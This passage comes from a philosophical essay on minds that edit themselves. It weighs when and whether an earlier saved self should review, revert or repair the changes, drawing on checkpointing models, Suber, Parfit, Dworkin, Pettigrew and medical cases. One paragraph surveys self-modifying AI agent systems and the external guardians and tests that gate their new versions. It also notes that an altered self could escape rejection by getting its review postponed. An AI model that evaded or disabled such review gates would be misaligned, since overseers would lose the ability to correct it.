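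These studies had small groups of people choose pictures, and several of the results only just reached statistical significance, so we can't tell how large the effect would be for a changed mind. The settled opinion also isn't necessarily more accurate, because people who can't go back make the best of bad choices as well as good ones. The man Clark describes was delighted with his bad choice. The judge would do better to give little weight to reported happiness, whether the report comes early or late, and look at what the altered self has done.

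### One bad change and one review

Waiting therefore improves the evidence, while reversion gets more expensive for the reasons in the previous section. A small model shows how the two might balance. Anna makes one bad change, and her earlier self reviews it once, on day *t*. If the judge misses the fault, it eventually costs 1,000 units. The chance that the fault has shown itself by day *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/5), which means that faults take five days to appear on average. Reversion costs *t*² units. The expected loss is then

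*L*(*t*) = 1,000 e^(−*t*/5) + *t*²(1 − e^(−*t*/5))

On day 1, the expected loss is about 819 because the judge has an 82 per cent chance of missing the fault, even though going back would lose only 1 unit. On day 30, the judge will almost certainly find the fault, but going back loses so much by then that the expected loss is 900. The expected loss is lowest on about day 11, at 218.

Hanson had warned about waiting "a week or a month". In this model, a review after a week gives an expected loss of 284, which is far better than Bailey's single day, but a review after a month is worse than Bailey's.

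After 31.6 days, *t*² exceeds 1,000, so reverting is worse than keeping the fault. The judge still has a veto, but a judge who weighed the two properly would never use it. The altered self could escape rejection just by getting the review postponed until then.

All these numbers are made up. The table shows what happens to the best whole day when one of them changes.

| Assumption | Best day | Expected loss |
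|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 11 | 218 |
| Faults take 1 day to show on average | 5 | 32 |
| Faults take 10 days to show on average | 14 | 394 |
| An undetected fault costs 10,000 | 20 | 576 |
| Reversion costs 20 units for each day elapsed | 11 | 306 |
| Reversion costs a tenth as much, 0.1*t*² | 20 | 58 |

The eleventh day therefore has no special importance. If faults take time to show, and reverting causes little loss at first and steadily more later, the best time for the review is between the first evening and the day the veto becomes empty. The review should come later if faults appear more slowly or reverting causes less loss. Making reverting less harmful also lowers the expected loss far more than choosing a better day does. If Anna spent the trial somewhere that cut the loss from reverting to a tenth, her total expected loss would fall from 218 to 58.

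If going back were equally hard on every day, the judge should wait until any fault had had time to appear. If it suddenly became harder on the afternoon Anna signed a lease, it would be sensible to hold the review that morning, whatever the date. The model also leaves out the harm a fault does before the review, which is a reason to hold the review earlier, and the possibility that the judge mistakenly rejects a good change.

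### Regular reviews and undetected faults

A mind that keeps editing itself needs a timetable. Let each review cost *c* days of the mind's life, let a fault occur every *M* days on average, and let *T* be the review interval. Nobody notices a fault until the next review, and the judge then restores the last accepted version, so the mind loses the whole interval, including any good days before the fault began. The fraction of its life that it wastes is roughly

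*c*/*T* + *T*/*M*

The first term falls as reviews become rarer and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

*T* = √(*cM*)

If a review takes a tenth of a day and a fault occurs every 200 days, the best interval between reviews is about 4.5 days, and the mind loses about 4.5 per cent of its time. Bailey's daily reviews would raise the loss to 10.5 per cent, nearly all of it time spent under review. With monthly reviews the mind would lose about 15 per cent, almost entirely because each fault could wipe out a month.

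*A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) gives a slightly different formula for how often a computer should save its work, √(2*cM*), which would give Anna 6.3 days. Young assumed that somebody notices a failure more or less when it happens, so the computer loses only half an interval of work on average. On his example machine, saving took 15 seconds and errors came about every 15 hours, so the best interval was 21 minutes. Anna needs the shorter interval because a new prejudice, unlike a crash, usually isn't noticed right away.

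*A survey on checkpointing strategies* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) derives the shorter one for "silent" errors, which corrupt a calculation without stopping it. The derivation counts the time spent checking the work in each interval as well as the time spent saving it, and starts with a check that catches every error, which Anna's judge doesn't have. If faults take five days on average to show, as in the single-review model, a judge who wakes every 4.5 days will catch only about a third of them at the first review. The gatekeeper will store the other two-thirds as part of the latest acceptable Anna. The survey describes the same problem in computers, where a checkpoint saved after an error occurs but before it is detected will contain the error, so restoring that checkpoint won't remove it.

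The first person to edit their mind wouldn't know *M* either. For computers, Bautista-Gomez and colleagues suggest starting with a guess and adjusting it, for instance by halving it when a failure comes early and doubling it after several intervals without one. They also report that many machines fail most often when new, and checkpoints on those machines should get further apart over time. Self-editing is probably similar, since trouble seems most likely soon after an edit. Young noticed that failures in practice come in clusters "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't". Someone who has just repaired their own mind should therefore expect another review soon.

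### An overnight check and a longer memory

In the example of Anna's single bad change, the gatekeeper could hold more than one review, waking the same pre-change copy on days 1, 3, 7, 14 and 21 and restoring it at the first review after the fault appears. With the original figures, this lowers the expected loss from 218 to about 89. Daily reviews for a month would lower it to about 55, not counting any loss from holding up to thirty-one reviews.

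Repeating the review lowers the expected loss only if the gatekeeper keeps the pre-change copy. Bailey's rolling procedure overwrites that copy after the first approval, so the expected loss stays at 819, the figure for a single review on the first day, even if Anna is reviewed daily for the rest of her life.

An overnight check suits Finney's purpose of keeping change gradual, because a sudden conversion shows at once and reversing it means losing a day. He never claimed the check would catch slow faults, but it does make the longer reviews more useful. If the overnight judge allows 1 unit of change a day and a pre-change copy wakes every eleven days, the mind can move at most 11 units before meeting a judge who remembers where it started. Without the overnight check, it could move 100 units on the first afternoon and make promises in its changed state for the next ten days, before that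 judge wakes.

The two kinds of review should have different powers. The overnight judge has seen one day of the altered self's life, so it should block only abrupt changes and obvious breakdowns, and its approval shouldn't erase the older copy. The longer review can consider whether a change has turned out well. Computer systems often use a similar division when saving copies. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe saving frequently to fast memory, which is enough for recovery from common minor errors, and less often to more durable storage, which also survives the loss of a whole machine.

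The overnight check also delays good changes, and some of these can't be made gradually. A person can become 1 per cent more trusting each day, but it is hard to see how a religious conversion could be split into steps that small. The gatekeeper could allow such a change for a fixed trial period if the earlier self had agreed to it beforehand.

### Changes that expire

Suber suggests that a machine could put a time limit on a change to its own code, so that any harm the change caused would be undone automatically. Some versions of Windows do this when a user changes the screen resolution. They restore the old setting after some seconds unless the user confirms the new one, because someone who can no longer see the screen can't find the button to undo the change. Similarly, an upload that had edited away its ability to make decisions couldn't decide to reverse the edit.

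The screen's owner is the right person to confirm the new setting, but the judge has to confirm a change to a mind. If the altered self could confirm its own change, Clark's man would do so immediately. The change lapses if the judge makes no decision, either because the judge can't tell which mind is better or because the altered self has managed to get the review postponed. This is the advantage over an ordinary review, since under Bailey's procedure the altered self would carry on.

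Suber's time limit also removes less than a reversion does. Deleting the edit that made Anna bold would leave her memories of that month, so she would still know her clients and what she had promised them. It would also leave any habits or opinions she had formed while bold. And as Suber points out, a temporary change can do permanent harm to other people.

A known expiry date would help the people around Anna. A client who knew that her boldness might be gone by the thirtieth could get an important contract confirmed by the judge or wait until the first of the month. The date might also help Anna, because if a confirmed change became permanent, she could begin to make the best of it. However, some students in Gilbert and Ebert's first experiment stayed lukewarm about their prints after the deadline had passed.

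### Trials in confinement and trials on a copy

Going by the model, the most valuable precaution seems to be making changes easy to reverse. Suber proposes that a machine might experiment on itself only when it has no important work to do, or only when it can't harm anyone. He compares this with Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer the ship while he listened to the Sirens. He also had the crew plug their ears with wax so that they wouldn't be tempted to steer toward the song.

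For Anna, the equivalent would be a month's holiday with no power to sign anything. She would not deal with clients during that time, so none of them would be dealing with someone who might forget them. She would still lose whatever she learned that month if she reversed the change, and the time away from her business would cost money even if the change turned out well. Odysseus had an easier problem because he knew what the danger was and that it would end once the ship had passed the island.

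She could avoid the holiday by trying the change on a copy while she kept working. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: IA vs. AI*, quotes a plan of this kind from Den Otter, a subscriber to the Extropians list. An upload would run copies of itself very slowly, experiment with their settings, and then end them or merge with them. If a test went well, the upload would adopt the new settings and start again with copies of its improved self. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed, which is a serious objection. Running the copies slowly also delays the evidence, though it lets the original react before they can do much. If a copy runs a hundred times slower than the original, sixty days of the copy's life take more than sixteen years of the original's.

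The original could run many copies at once instead. Sixty copies making 50 decisions each would produce the 3,000 decisions in a day. That would satisfy the 3/*n* rule for faults that are present from the start, such as a tendency to misjudge prices. But the copies wouldn't reveal a fault that takes two weeks to develop, because none of them would have run for that long.

A successful trial also leaves the original with a choice. Suber's options include keeping both minds, letting the copy replace the original, and making the same change in the original. If the copy takes over, Anna loses everything she did during the trial, which is the loss she was trying to avoid. If she makes the change in herself, she keeps her recent experiences but becomes somebody nobody has tested, because the copy didn't have those experiences. The difference between her and the copy will usually be small after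 a week, but it may not be after a year.

Programs that rewrite their own code already keep earlier versions, though mostly as starting points for further experiments. Their theoretical ancestor, the Gödel machine, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change increased its expected utility, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts, so the old program would in effect approve the new one in advance. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with tests. Its coding agents produce altered versions of themselves, and the system tests these and archives some as possible parents of later versions. The agents can't edit the archive's rules. *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the archive but also lets agents rewrite the procedure that generates their successors. Both systems use test results to select versions, and no earlier version examines a later one. The Huxley-Gödel Machine,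 which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, reverses Bailey's arrangement by rating a version on how well its descendants perform. The closest match to his gatekeeper is in *Exo* (2026), where a separate guardian program activates a new version only if it passes a check. By default, the guardian checks only that the code builds. A later rollback preserves the record of what the agent tried, so the restored version can learn from the mistake.

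### Repair forward

If the judge can correct the fault and keep the rest of the altered self, a late review becomes much less dangerous. In the single-review model, suppose repair loses 50 units whenever it takes place. Reversion loses less than that only during the first week. After thirty days the judge would choose repair, and the expected loss would be about 52, compared with 900 under reversion. Because the loss from repair doesn't grow with time, Anna's judge could wait for good evidence. The empty veto would no longer matter much either, because the judge would have a better option.

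The judge first has to find the fault, and temporarily undoing a change can help. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a method for software assistants that edit themselves (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). When an assistant breaks a rule, the system undoes one edit and replays the situation. It attributes the violation to that edit if the violation disappears and at least 60 per cent of the assistant's measured improvement remains. The system then attempts at most two repairs. A repaired version passes if it performs at least as well as the version the assistant started from and commits no violations when the system replays the known cases. Whether to admit a version that passes is a separate decision.

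Anna's gatekeeper could do something similar with a copy that had all her memories of the month but not the edit. If the copy met the client with the ugly logo and was polite about it, the edit probably caused Anna's rudeness. The judge could then tone down the boldness in the living Anna, who would keep her memories of the month. This assumes that the edit can still be separated from everything that followed it. If Anna has since made friends who admire her rudeness, the copy may be rude even without the edit.

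Repairs can also cause new faults. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes an agent whose proposed changes to itself had to pass an external check. Of the 383 changes rejected after replaying past cases, 211 (55 per cent) had helped with the failure they were meant to fix but made some other protected behaviour worse. A judge who checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211. The number of such conflicts may be higher, since each round of checks covered at most two protected cases.

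The same work found that performance declined as individually approved changes accumulated, so a series of corrections can also cause drift. Each repair therefore needs its own review, and the gatekeeper should keep the pre-change copy until the repaired mind has passed that review. The gatekeeper can compare the whole mind with the copy, whereas a list of successful repairs would cover only the faults somebody had noticed.

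### Faults that only other people bring out

Confinement, test copies and replayed cases all limit the harm from mistakes by keeping the mind away from the people they would affect. But a mind that has become jealous, domineering or easy to flatter may show no sign of it until it deals with other people. Anna's boldness, for example, might be pleasant on a holiday by herself but disastrous in a negotiation.

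In the model, confinement reduced the expected loss from 218 to 58, assuming faults appeared as quickly as they do without it. If they take about three times as long to appear in confinement, the advantage disappears. If instead some faults appear at the normal speed and others never appear in confinement, a confined trial by itself does worse than an ordinary one when more than about one fault in six is hidden. The hidden share is presumably small when the change is a new taste for mathematics, but it could easily be most of the faults when the change is boldness.

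Realistic simulated people would help, but a simulated client who reacts exactly as a real one would is another mind with interests of its own. Bailey recognised this when he considered simulating himself. Cruder simulations would miss some of the reactions that matter.

The trial could instead run in two stages. The altered self spends twenty days in confinement, and the judge reviews it. If it passes, it returns to ordinary life, and the same pre-change copy wakes eleven days later to review it again. Suppose three faults in ten appear only in company, and that going back at the second review loses 40 units for the confined period plus 121 for the open one. The expected loss is then about 107, compared with 340 for confinement alone and 218 for the ordinary trial. Most of that remaining loss comes from the faults that appear only in company, which the judge has to catch while real clients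 are involved.

Anna could further reduce the disruption of going back by dealing at first only with people who know about the second review and have agreed to put up with a reversion. Old friends might volunteer, but they would probably forgive a rude remark that would lose her a client, so they may be slow to notice that the change has made her rude.

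## Whether the earlier self is entitled to overrule the later one

Suppose bold Anna gets through both stages of her trial. Her clients are happy, she has harmed nobody, and she wants to stay as she is. Her earlier self examines her carefully, understands her reasonably well, and still rejects her. The gatekeeper can enforce that verdict, but it isn't obvious that it should.

Suber's essay on self-modifying machines comes closest to a direct answer. It is about programs that can rewrite their own code and would pass any fair test of personhood. Suber expects humans to face the same questions once their tools for changing themselves are precise enough.

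### Consenting to one's own backup

Suber defines paternalism as limiting people's freedom for their own good, or helping them against their will. Preventing harm to others is a separate matter, so we can stop Gandhi's murderous successor without deciding whether paternalism is justified. That reason doesn't apply to bold Anna, who has changed only herself.

A machine might write what Suber calls a "living will", consenting in advance to restoration from a backup if it botches a change to itself. Suber thinks restoring the machine is both permissible and compassionate if it has defined "botched" clearly enough that the restoration is more its own will than anybody else's. If the machine left no instructions and has made itself incompetent, we might restore it anyway, for the same reason we sober up friends before they get married or join the army. But if it is competent and likes its new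 state, restoring it overrides its consent. Suber compares this to "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim, on the ground that the Methodist would never have agreed to the conversion.

Bailey consented in advance, since he designed the procedure for his own mind. But his definition of failure was vague, since "weird" could also describe the new Muslim. Vagueness matters less here than in an ordinary living will, because the earlier self who wrote the definition wakes up and can explain what he meant. It is still unfair to the altered self, who can't know beforehand what would count as too weird.

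Suber isn't sure whether enforcing a living will is paternalism with consent or no paternalism at all. Enforcement goes against what he calls the machine's "current and perhaps incompetent will" but follows its earlier, competent one. The justification depends mostly on the possibility that the current will is incompetent. If the machine was competent then and is competent now, the living will shows only what it wanted earlier.

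Suber discusses that conflict in another example, in which Hal 1.0 makes an experimental version of itself, Hal 1.1, and each wants to erase the other. Each is trying to force "Hal" to be a version that it would rather not be, which Suber calls self-paternalism. He compares it to signing a contract, setting up an irrevocable trust, committing oneself to a mental institution or pouring away all the alcohol in the house. Whether it is acceptable might depend on whether we may do to ourselves what we couldn't do to others, and on whether a copy counts as the same person. But unlike a rejected Anna, the later self in each of these arrangements is still alive and can object. Someone who has poured away their alcohol can also buy more.

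Suber also discusses Mill's example of a man about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. Most people Suber has discussed it with would stop the man only to tell him about the danger, and would let him cross if he still wanted to. By the same reasoning, Anna's earlier self could interrupt her, show her what she had overlooked and ask her to think again. It wouldn't allow reversion, because that would bring back the earlier Anna instead of giving the bold Anna better information.

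### Desire surfing

A mind can consent to every change it makes and still become somebody its first self would have hated. Suber calls this *desire surfing*. A machine pursuing desire A rewrites part of its code and, as a side effect, comes to want B. It rewrites itself again to get B, and comes to want C. He sees no reason why the series should ever stop, and nothing to prevent a later desire from being abhorrent by the machine's earlier standards.

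This is drift again, but Suber thinks there may be nothing wrong with it so long as nobody else gets hurt. The machine agreed to pursue A until B seemed better, and then to pursue B until C did. Many sane adults have likewise become people their younger selves would have deplored, and have concluded that the young don't understand what is worth wanting. Preventing such changes would "put a brake on development" by letting earlier competent decisions constrain later competent ones. On this view, the rolling judge has the better claim to authority because it lets the surfer continue, and the fixed judge is an imposition.

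Suber counts only consent given before a change. If somebody made you vile and made you like it, you would consent afterwards, but that consent would be worthless. The same rule should apply to reversion. The restored Anna will be glad that the gatekeeper restored her, just as the bold Anna was glad to be bold, and neither reaction is evidence of who was right.

Unfortunately, Clark's man passes this test, because he chose beforehand to feel proud. Suber's argument gives no grounds for interfering with his pride unless the man has become incompetent.

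There is an exception if the machine wants B only because of amateur surgery it performed on itself while pursuing A. Its later consents may then rest on a mistake or on something like coercion. This exception could easily apply to almost every case, because every desire in the chain after A is a side effect of an edit. Suber's examples suggest a narrower version. He thinks a machine that goes looking for the secret of joy and decides that tranquillity is better has learned something and deserves respect. Another machine operates on itself to cure its migraines and becomes a being that can't stop causing them, though it still finds them insufferable.

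The first machine can explain to its earlier self why it changed its mind, while the second would presumably be grateful to be changed back. Suber borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what we want and what we want to want. An alcoholic may want a drink and also want to be rid of the craving. If an altered self wishes it didn't have its new desire, it wants help, and an earlier self that removes the desire is hardly overruling the later one.

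Suber points out that a machine whose craving is stronger than its wish to reform might use its editing power to delete the wish, along with the guilt it causes. The altered self would then sincerely report that it has no regrets. Even without a veto, the stored copy would be useful as a record that the regrets existed and were removed.

### The nobleman and his wife

The best-known argument for the earlier self's authority is a story in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will one day inherit large estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade with age. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. In middle age he loses his ideals and begs her to revoke the document.

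Parfit expects us to agree that the wife should refuse. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains that this is puzzling because the recipient of a promise can normally release the person who made it, so the husband should be able to release his wife. Parfit's solution is that the middle-aged man is, in some sense that matters morally, not the man to whom she made the promise. He can no more release her than Pettigrew could release his father from a promise to his mother. What matters is *connectedness*, the extent to which two selves share memories, beliefs, intentions and values.

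Old-version review has an advantage over the nobleman's arrangement, because the gatekeeper can run the earlier self again, show it what has happened since, and ask what it would decide. The nobleman's wife has to guess what the young man would say if he could see the next twenty years. He might have relented, for example, on learning that the peasants would lose the land to a moneylender within a month.

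The argument from connectedness also weakens the earlier self's claim. Parfit (1973) had already argued in *Later selves and moral principles* that past commitments bind us less when the connections are weak, since we may regard the later self as distinct from the one who made them. The earlier Anna therefore faces a dilemma. If bold Anna is still the same person, she can cancel the arrangement, as anyone who changes their mind can. If she is a different person, she can't cancel it, but she never agreed to it either, and people have no right to sign away the lives of others.

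The nobleman avoids the dilemma because he gives away land. A document that gave away his middle-aged self would be much harder to defend. The earlier Anna might similarly argue that the business, the savings and the house are hers. That could justify giving them back to her, but not erasing bold Anna, who could live somewhere else. Bailey rules that out because of a shortage of memory, a practical reason that might no longer apply if storage were cheaper.

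### Dworkin, Dresser and the contented patient

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the earlier self's authority in a case closer to Bailey's, because it concerns the later self's survival. *Life's Dominion* (1993) describes Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a visiting medical student thought one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier Margo had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she became demented. She now gets pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

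Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as the pleasure Margo takes in her days, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life as a whole go well. He thought autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so the choice she made when she could is the only exercise of her autonomy others can respect.

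The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people don't think of their lives as stories that need the right ending. Those who do may still be badly wrong about what dementia will be like, and they can't correct the mistake once they have lost the ability to reconsider. Dresser would have Margo's doctors attend to the woman in front of them, who is enjoying herself and isn't in pain.

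Waking the earlier self partly answers the complaint about its ignorance. If Margo had left a backup, it could spend a day with her before deciding. It might be horrified to see her paint the same picture every morning, or relieved to find that she didn't mind.

Dworkin's argument also falls well short of giving the earlier self a general veto. He gave the earlier decision authority because Margo had lost the capacity to make a new one. If a competent patient revokes a directive, Dworkin would have doctors respect the change of mind. Bold Anna is competent, so Dworkin would take her side, even though he is one of the earlier self's strongest defenders. He and Dresser disagree only about altered selves that have lost their judgement but are happy. If Clark's man kept editing himself until he could do nothing except feel proud, Dworkin could support restoring him because the man had once valued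 achievement. Dresser's argument implies that he should be left as he is for as long as he enjoys feeling proud.

### Is changing back just another change?

A blunter argument for the later self is that going back is no better than any other change. Bold Anna has the same reason to resist reversion as the earlier Anna had to avoid a change of values, so someone who cared equally about both would have no reason to prefer the original change or its reversal.

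Even where nothing else favours the older values, the earlier self can appeal to a bargain. People who fear what an experiment may do to their values will refuse useful experiments, but they will try more of them if they can count on a way back. The bold Anna perhaps exists only because the cautious Anna trusted the gatekeeper, and people would soon stop using a gatekeeper that let every altered self stay altered if it was happy. That is a reason to keep the arrangement in general. Courts enforce contracts people regret for the same sort of reason, although they don't enforce every contract, and one that ends somebody's life would be an obvious exception.

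The symmetry also disappears if the altered self has learned something. Suppose an upload used to think that animals felt no pain, then studied the evidence and gave up meat. Its values seem to have changed, but it may only have learned what its old concern about suffering required. Reverting the upload would erase that discovery without making it any truer to itself. An earlier self who heard the evidence might well agree, which is another reason to have the two selves talk before anybody reverts.

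### Debts to past selves

The philosopher Richard Brandt held that past desires should carry no weight. He thought it would be strange to decide what to do for oneself partly by what one wanted ten years ago. If Brandt was right, the earlier self has no standing to judge once the altered self exists, but Pettigrew argues that he was wrong.

Many people feel that a lifelong atheist who wants a priest on his deathbed shouldn't call one, an example Brandt attributed to Parfit and James Griffin. Pettigrew doesn't think this shows that past values count. He suspects that the man's values haven't changed and that terror is interfering with his acting on them. Pettigrew contrasts him with an atheist who visits the Vatican, returns day after day to stand in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and finds God. She has a car accident on her way home and calls for a priest as she is dying. Pettigrew thinks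 we are much readier to accept her choice, because her values really have changed.

The same contrast would help the judge. If bold Anna still has her old values but a rush of excitement keeps her from acting on them, her earlier self can correct her on the basis of what she values now. If she has changed as the woman in the Vatican did, the earlier self needs a better argument.

Pettigrew's better argument rests on gratitude. In his example, Blandine spent years wanting to be a musician, and gave up time with her friends for practice and schoolwork. Two weeks ago her values changed suddenly, and now she wants to study particle physics. She has a university place only because of work her earlier selves did when they cared about music, and Pettigrew thinks she owes it to them to give their wishes some weight when a friend asks her to join a band. He compares her to a granddaughter whose grandmother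 put aside her painting to educate her, and who considers her late grandmother's hopes when deciding whether to go to university.

Pettigrew's Beneficiary Principle holds that a self that has justly benefited from its past selves' sacrifices must give some weight to what they wanted. The obligation grows with the sacrifice, and it is stronger if the later self sought the benefit than if it could not have refused it. A sacrifice made in the expectation of repayment is an investment and creates no such obligation. Pettigrew adds this condition to prevent what he calls moral blackmail, where people do favours to put others under an obligation.

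By this standard, the earlier Anna may be owed less than she thinks. If she made herself bolder so that a more confident successor would build up the business she loved, she was investing in her own project. She has a better claim based on the years she spent learning her trade simply to give her later selves a choice of careers. Even then, she is owed only some weight in the decision, and Pettigrew never suggests that she could be owed a veto.

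### How much each self should count

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of selves at different times. In his view, the self making a decision should use a weighted average of how all the selves value each outcome. He allows it to give more weight to selves that are closer to it in time, memories, beliefs and values.

His figures for a woman choosing between two careers fit Anna's review neatly. The judge rates life as bold Anna at 2. Bold Anna rates it at 18. If the gatekeeper reverts her, every self from then on will rate the old life at 6, as the judge does. Let *α* be the total weight that the judge gives to bold Anna. Keeping her is then worth

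2(1 − *α*) + 18*α*

and reversion is worth 6. The judge should keep her if *α* is more than a quarter. So the judge can dislike the altered self and still be wrong to reject it.

If bold Anna were ecstatic and rated her life at 98, a weight of just over 4 per cent would be enough, so it seems that any altered self could save itself by editing in more delight. Pettigrew deals with a similar problem in the case of Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that by retirement he will want his children to have it. The more extreme the retired Fernando's preference is, the further his values are from the present Fernando's, and the less weight he gets. The same rule would protect the judge from Clark's man, as long as the weight fell fast enough to cancel the growing delight. The calculation also assumes that we can compare one self's 18 with another's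 6, a difficulty Pettigrew spends a chapter on.

A deeper problem is that the weights depend on who calculates them. Bold Anna is as far from the judge as the judge is from her, so she would give most of the weight to herself if she did the calculation. The method covers how each self should use the power to decide, but not which self should have it. In ordinary life, the passage of time determines who has it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short summary of his own view, Pettigrew says that the present self holds the power for a while and then hands it on to its successor. Old-version review gives the power back to a self that has already handed it on.

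Pettigrew describes a group of people who must take turns making decisions, because a kidnapper lets only one of them decide at a time. He thinks whoever is deciding must consider what the others want. That seems the least we can ask of the judge. If she gave no weight to bold Anna's contentment, she would be abusing her turn, even if the rules allowed it.

### When both selves vote for the wrong life

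*Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), the Krister Bykvist paper from which Pettigrew took his title, is about what would be good for the person. It argues that how you feel about a life counts only if you are actually leading it. How you would have felt about that life had you never led it is irrelevant. This seems to count against the earlier self as judge, because it isn't living the altered life it is judging.

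In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) shows why he wants to exclude such opinions. His model assigns a life a positive number if the person favours it, a negative number if they dislike it, and zero if they are indifferent. His figures could describe Anna as follows.

| | Her attitude to the old life | Her attitude to the bold life |
|---|---|---|
| If she lives the old life | 0 | −2 |
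| If she lives the bold life | 8 | 6 |

In both rows Anna prefers the old life, so both versions of her would vote to revert. Cautious Anna is indifferent to her own life and dislikes the bold one. Bold Anna likes both lives but remembers the old one as slightly better.

Two principles that seem harmless contradict each other here. The first is that if a person would prefer one life to another whichever she led, that life is better for her. This makes the old life better. The second is that a life is good for a person exactly when she would favour it while leading it. This makes the bold life good for Anna, at 6, but not the old life, at 0, so the old life can't be better. Bykvist concludes that we should judge which life is better by how the person feels about each while leading it, rather than by her preferences between them. Reversion would then move Anna, with the full support of both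 selves, from a life she likes to one she is indifferent to.

Pettigrew's method has a similar consequence, which he accepts. He imagines choosing between two novels when he knows that, whichever he reads, he will later prefer to have read the one about the large group of friends. On his method, he should still read the other one, because it will leave him happier with what he has read.

Bykvist considers the reply that sensible people stop wanting a life when they learn that they wouldn't like it. This is true of many wants, but not of ideals. He says he wants to be honest in the future, even in a future where he has become dishonest and lazy. An earlier self could likewise object to an altered self who lies cheerfully, while conceding that the liar has a pleasant life, much as the young nobleman would have objected to a comfortable landlord.

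Bykvist can tell us that a reversion would be bad for Anna, but not whether her earlier self may insist on it. His theory would also favour Clark's man, who likes his life very much, if it counted every preference. The 2007 paper avoids disputes about which preferences matter by assuming that all of them are already rational, autonomous and authentic, but that assumption is what is in dispute when a mind writes its own preferences.

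### A patient who chose mania

Doctors sometimes have to decide which of a patient's selves to obey. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Surgeons had implanted electrodes deep in his brain to treat his symptoms. Three years later the stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and was no longer mentally competent. A mood stabiliser didn't help.

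When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood returned to normal and he could judge his situation again, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he was bedridden. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or in a psychiatric hospital, able to move but manic. The doctors asked him to choose while he was clear-headed. He chose the stimulation and the mania, and they had him committed to a psychiatric ward as he wished.

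The case looks like a review by the earlier self, but it gives more support to Suber's position that authority belongs to the competent self. The doctors gave the decision to the clear-headed man because he was competent, and they would have had the same reason if the clear-headed state had been the new one. His surprising decision also shows that a competent self may knowingly choose an altered self that it would never trust with its money.

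The patient was a better judge than Bailey's in one respect, because he wasn't a copy from three years before and had lived through the mania himself. His choice is also more credible because it went against his interest in remaining clear-headed, whereas Bailey's judge survives by rejecting its rival. But he made it when his body was at its worst, and someone who can hardly move may agree to almost anything. This is also only one case, and his disease forced a choice between sanity and being able to walk that few uploads would face.

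### Directives that bind people during illness

Some people with bipolar disorder would like to sign a *self-binding directive*, which instructs doctors to treat them during a future episode of serious illness even if they refuse at the time. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed an internet survey about these directives, completed in late 2017 by 932 people in Britain with a self-reported diagnosis. Of the 565 who explained their views in their own words, 463 (82 per cent) supported the directives, 37 were ambivalent and 65 opposed them. For 411 of the supporters (89 per cent), the main reason was that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill.

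These respondents know both states, as Mill required of a competent judge, and most of them wanted the well self to have authority over the ill one. Their answers are better evidence for the earlier self's authority than any of the thought experiments. But the respondents were volunteers, and about four in ten of those who completed the survey didn't explain their answer. Respondents were also presumably well enough to fill in a questionnaire, so the survey mostly recorded the views of well selves, who stood to gain the authority. Some of those who opposed giving the well self this authority said that their thinking when unwell was valid too.

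The comparison with Bailey's procedure fails mainly because bipolar episodes end. The person who signed the directive recovers, remembers at least some of what happened, and can rewrite the document if the doctors went too far. Bold Anna isn't having an episode, and if nobody interferes, she may stay bold for the rest of her life, with no later Anna returning to judge what the doctors did.

The law is more cautious than the respondents. The Dutch law on compulsory mental health care, in force since 2020, recognises self-binding declarations, but a judge must still authorise the treatment. In England and Wales, people can refuse treatment in advance under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 but can't oblige doctors to provide it, and doctors can override many refusals when they detain someone under mental health law. The Mental Health Act 2025, which takes effect in stages, encourages people to record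 their wishes in "advance choice documents" that clinicians must consider but needn't follow.

Both systems therefore put somebody else between the directive and its enforcement. In Bailey's procedure, the judge is one of the two parties to the dispute, so nobody impartial decides whether the altered self is competent. The procedure needs an independent assessor at least for that question, since Suber and Dworkin both make so much depend on competence. If the assessor found the altered self incompetent, the judge could reject it under the living will. If not, the judge could still argue with it, remind it of its debts and ask it to go back voluntarily.

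### A patient who lost her implant

Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook (2023) describe a patient who reverted against her wishes. She had severe epilepsy and joined the first human trial of an implant that monitored the brain and warned of an approaching seizure. The researchers interviewed her over six years. With the implant she felt more capable and more in control of her life, and she came to regard the device as part of herself. She later had to have it removed, which she experienced as losing the person she had become, and her distress persisted long afterwards.

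She had agreed to join the trial before she knew what living with the implant would be like. Her consent didn't lessen the loss, and by then she was competent and objected. This is the closest real case to a contented altered self facing reversion, and it suggests that an agreement signed beforehand can leave out most of what matters to the person who later has to keep it.

The implant patient's case differs from Anna's. The implant gave warnings and didn't edit her values, although the confidence it gave her seems to have changed a good deal else. No earlier self reviewed and rejected her, and the woman who volunteered for the trial would probably have been delighted with the result. The case also rests on a single patient's account of her own experience. The most important difference is that she remembered having the implant, so she could tell the researchers what she lost when it was removed.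 A restored upload wouldn't remember being the altered self unless the gatekeeper gave it some of the memories. Without them, it wouldn't know what it had lost, so its lack of complaint wouldn't be evidence that the reversion had been harmless.

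## What overwriting destroys, and who answers for what the rejected self did

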